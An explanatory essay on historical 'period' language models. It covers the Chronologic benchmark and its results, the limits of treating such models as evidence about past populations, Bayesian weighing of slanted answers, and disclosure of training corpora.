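A fair test of a period model needs answers from the period. *Chronologic*, a benchmark from September 2026, takes nearly all its correct answers from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. These include diaries, trial records, textbooks, and books published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. The benchmark avoids famous works because modern models may have memorised them. In a check on 16 of the books, four modern models supplied none of the obscure names in 240 attempts.

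Each of the 866 questions comes with a description of the context in which somebody might have answered it. One asks how important Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British official, was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have given in 1922. Basu credited Indians in his book, since they had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. One wrong answer, from an 1882 British government report, credits Macaulay. Both views are old, so a model can't pass by sounding old-fashioned. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions, its score for writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

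About a tenth of the questions have more than one correct answer, because people in the same position said different things. For example, one asks what a liberal British politician in the early 1840s might have called the "necessaries of life". Another 62 questions reward a model for declining to answer. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the standpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. The correct reply is "insufficient information", because nobody made such antennas until the 1940s. To get this right, a period model has to treat the term as unfamiliar instead of inventing a meaning for it, while a modern model, which has been trained on plenty of text about ferrite rods, has to work out that they came later.

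*Chronologic* scores models in two ways. Likelihood scoring checks whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. In free writing, the model writes an answer, and Claude models compare it with authentic and wrong answers. On the hardest questions, a statistical method turns the wins and losses into a score, scaled so that authentic text averages 90. Because model judges have faults, the researchers left Anthropic's models out of the test and had six people compare 90 pairs of answers. These readers agreed with the automatic scoring 68.9 per cent of the time and with one another 66.7 per cent of the time.

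| Model | How scored | Filling gaps in a passage | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | Likelihood | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin | Likelihood | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on period text | Likelihood | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Likelihood | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| talkie-1930, chat | Free writing | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
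| GPT-4o | Free writing | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | Free writing | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Free writing | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Under likelihood scoring, talkie beats its modern twin in every column, though the twin beat it on Levine and colleagues' knowledge tests. The ranking reverses when the questions come from another century. Style accounts for some of talkie's lead, since authentic answers are written in old prose. Style probably matters less for knowledge questions, where many answers are just a name or a number, and talkie still leads by about ten points there.

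In free writing, talkie falls far behind. Its post-training did not prepare it for the complicated instructions in many of the tasks. It is also a fairly small model, compared here with commercial systems that can reason at length before they answer. It still scored higher than GPT-4o on period passages, 32.9 to 26.0. The modern twin did not take the free-writing test, so the results can't separate the effect of the corpus from the effects of size and post-training. The difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra is too small to be statistically significant, since that takes a gap of about 11 points in writing scores.

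The two kinds of score also measure different abilities. A model gets a high likelihood score only if its probabilities resemble those of the period's writing across many possible sentences. It can do well in free writing by producing just one suitable passage, and it can first reason about what the writer would and would not have known. Similarly, someone who grew up in Boston in the 1880s would have noticed at once that a sentence sounded wrong, perhaps without being able to explain why. A modern historian can explain it and write a fair imitation, but may include something modern by mistake.

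GPT-4o was asked to write as an American military engineer in 1861, discussing whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. It wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", which suggests hindsight about which kind won. The answer scored about 16 out of 100. Newer models make fewer such mistakes but tend to exaggerate. Their characters say *thee* and *thou* where nobody would have, and their women are too pious. These errors all lean toward a modern stereotype of the past, which an average score of 71.7 doesn't measure. When the reasoning models were offered one of their own weak answers beside the authentic text, though, they rejected it 71 to 84 per cent of the time.

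*Chronologic* therefore suggests that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from better reasoning rather than from keeping models ignorant, and cites Gadamer on how understanding the past brings its horizon together with ours. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues instead that ignorance of the future is what makes a period model useful, since a diarist doesn't know how events will turn out, while a modern model has to suppress that knowledge. Which kind of model is better depends on the job. A teacher who wants a passable Victorian character for a classroom can use a modern model. A historian who wants to measure how probable each piece of advice in a 1910 conduct book was in different decades, countries and genres needs a model whose probabilities come from the period. *Chronologic* found no such model good enough to rely on yet.

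### Whether a period model speaks for past people

*Chronologic* compares models with writing from a period, but many researchers want to learn about the people who lived then. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed using period models in psychology. As Varnum explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, psychologists can't survey ancient Romans or Vikings, so they infer past values from indirect traces such as divorce records. A model trained on a society's writing might answer their questionnaires directly. Varnum cites a study in which simulated participants reproduced the results of 70 modern survey experiments with a correlation of about 0.9. That study could check its simulations against living people, but researchers simulating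 Vikings would have no one to check against.

Göttlich and colleagues, the team behind Ranke-4B, call period models tools for reconstructing historical "thought worlds" and hope to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back in time. Breen opens *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* by asking readers to imagine talking to "the collective consciousness of an era". The Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD* describes populations of "virtual ancestors".

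*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) argues that these models capture the structure of surviving texts and don't simulate past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and preservation all affected which texts we have. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) makes a similar complaint about talkie, which generated the claim that a woman "is inferior to a man intellectually". Polay, Farr and Jack worry that a casual user will think everybody believed this in 1930, whereas they believe that mainly the white elite did. But that is also a claim about a population, and supporting it would take evidence from outside talkie's corpus.

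Varnum accepts that surviving text over-represents educated elites and suggests two corrections. One is to adjust a model's answers using what psychologists know about how social class affects people today. This assumes that class had the same effects in the past, which is something a researcher might want to test. The other is to compare the answers with other historical records, which is sounder but works only where such records exist.

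Even a perfect model of a population's writing cannot, from that writing alone, show what the people who left none thought. If 10 per cent of a population left any writing, and 70 per cent of those writers opposed a reform, opposition in the whole population could be anywhere from 7 per cent, if everyone else supported the reform, to 97 per cent, if everyone else opposed it.

Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" that separates three kinds of claim by how much they assume. For a model with a 1913 cutoff, they might look like this:

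| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Books in the corpus call women hysterical more often than men | Counting such phrases in the corpus |
| Discursive | Published opponents of women's suffrage often argued that women already had influence through the home | Reading speeches and pamphlets, including some from outside the corpus |
| Population | Most British adults opposed women's suffrage | Evidence about people who published nothing, such as petitions or private letters |

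A model is best suited to textual claims, especially about patterns too diffuse to count. It can help with discursive claims by suggesting which arguments to look for. Underwood and colleagues describe a more ambitious use, in which models are trained with and without the work of a group of writers, such as the New Woman novelists of the late nineteenth century, and their opinions about marriage are compared. This would measure the novels' effect on a model, but their effect on readers, many of whom never wrote about marriage, would still need separate evidence.

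Yakura and colleagues ran a small test of the population kind. They turned moral questions from old surveys into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support her, and sampled talkie's verdict 25 times per question. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls and were first asked between the mid-1930s and 1969. On five of these, talkie's verdict agreed with the polls. Tossing a coin for each question would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time. The polls also postdate the corpus, some by decades. Yakura and colleagues treat the result as evidence about talkie's voice and not as a measure of opinion in 1930.

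Yakura and colleagues warn against treating a period model as a person sampled from the past, but people who talk to one may still draw conclusions about the population of that time. In the main experiment, 240 participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind and honest, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then tried to predict the moral judgements of either talkie or GPT-5.5, and chatted with it, in a single session with a median length of 22 minutes. Afterwards, the average rating had fallen from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5. The talkie group often asked about women's rights, race and homosexuality, where they probably expected the largest differences from today.

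### Weighing a slanted answer

Even a heavily slanted model can provide evidence, as long as its answers depend at least partly on the facts. Suppose a model praises a policy 90 per cent of the time when the policy is good and 80 per cent of the time when it is bad. Among 100 good policies and 100 bad ones, it will praise 90 good ones and 80 bad ones, so a policy it praises has a 90 in 170 chance of being good, or 53 per cent. It will criticise the other 10 good policies and 20 bad ones, so a policy it criticises has a 10 in 30 chance of being good, or 33 per cent.

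The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of this answer if the policy is good ÷ chance of this answer if it is bad)

Praise multiplies the odds by 90/80, or 1.125, and criticism by 10/20, or 0.5. A reader who began with no opinion should hardly react to the praise but should take the criticism fairly seriously. Readers of a party newspaper reason the same way when it attacks one of the party's own ministers.

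Asking the model again doesn't help much. Ten independent, favourable answers would raise the probability from 50 to 76 per cent. But if the model gives the same verdict every time it considers a policy, the other nine answers add nothing to the first, and the probability stays at 53 per cent. Other models with the same slant may also add little.

The rule also covers a model that could not have known better. If nothing in its corpus bears on whether a policy works, it will praise good and bad policies equally often. Its answer then leaves the reader's odds unchanged, and the reader should ignore it however confident it sounds. If the corpus ends before the policy began but covers similar policies, the answer has some value as a forecast. Removing a slant doesn't make a model informative, either. A model that praised half of all policies at random would have no slant, but its answers wouldn't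 help the reader tell good policies from bad ones.

Claims about past populations have the same problem. If women who left no writing had mostly thought themselves men's intellectual equals, talkie would still have generated the sentence about women's inferiority, because those women's opinions could not have affected its corpus. The sentence is good evidence that such statements appeared in print, but almost no evidence of what those women believed.

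Nobody knows a model's rates exactly. A tester could estimate them from policies whose results are known, but with 100 good and 100 bad policies, a measured difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing the margin to three points would take more than a thousand of each, and people would disagree about which policies were good. The rates may also change with the language of the question, as they did when Waight and colleagues asked about China in Chinese and English. Asking a slanted model for arguments and documents is often more useful than asking it for a verdict, because a reader can check those without knowing how slanted the model is.

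### What developers should disclose

In 2018 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Batya Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement. The statement would explain why the dataset's makers chose the texts, which variety of language the texts represent, who wrote and annotated them, and in what circumstances.

Yakura and colleagues add requirements for period models used in experiments. Researchers should report the corpus, its size and its cutoff, what they do and don't claim the model represents, and any comparison with evidence from the period. They should also list every component of the finished system and say whether it meets the cutoff. Talkie's public website, for example, uses a modern model to flag offensive messages. A modern filter that only hides text is less of a problem than one that rewrites it, but users need to know which kind the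 system uses.

Users need to know more than a model's cutoff year. Talkie's is the end of 1930, yet the model tended to date itself to around 1860. Developers should therefore also publish how much text comes from each decade, what their filters removed, how much of the text is repeated, and which models judged the answers in post-training. Luo and colleagues publish the share of their corpus that comes from each source. Levine and colleagues name the kinds of document and some of the collections they used, but Polay and colleagues criticise them for not releasing the training sources themselves.

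Some disclosure is now legally required. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, developers list the main public datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10 per cent of web domains by volume. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to disclose the sources of their datasets and the period in which they collected the data.

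These rules help copyright holders more than people looking for a slant. Waight and colleagues found that only 12 per cent of the web pages containing state-coordinated text were on known government or news sites, so a list of domains would not reveal most of it. The date of collection can also mislead, because a developer could truthfully report collecting data in 2025 even if every book in it was Victorian. Outsiders would learn far more if they could search the corpus, as researchers can with FineWeb or Dolma, but they would still have to test the model to learn how the text affected its answers.

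Widening the corpus is a more direct remedy, but it also has limits. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's ability in many languages doesn't reliably predict how well it fits the cultures of the people who speak them. It recommends testing the two separately.

Much of the text missing from models of the past is unavailable for training. Polay and colleagues point out that many people's words never appeared in print, that much of what did hasn't been digitised, and that most scanned handwriting still needs transcribing. Levine and colleagues plan to add other languages, which should add some new perspectives. But they can't include later text without defeating the model's purpose, so a good period model will always have a limited perspective, and its users need an accurate description of that perspective. Talkie's website covers some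 answers with a notice that they are "potentially inappropriate" and a button to show them anyway. Polay and colleagues would prefer a notice explaining that the answer is probably incomplete and at best a narrow view of the past, a warning that would be just as useful on inoffensive answers.
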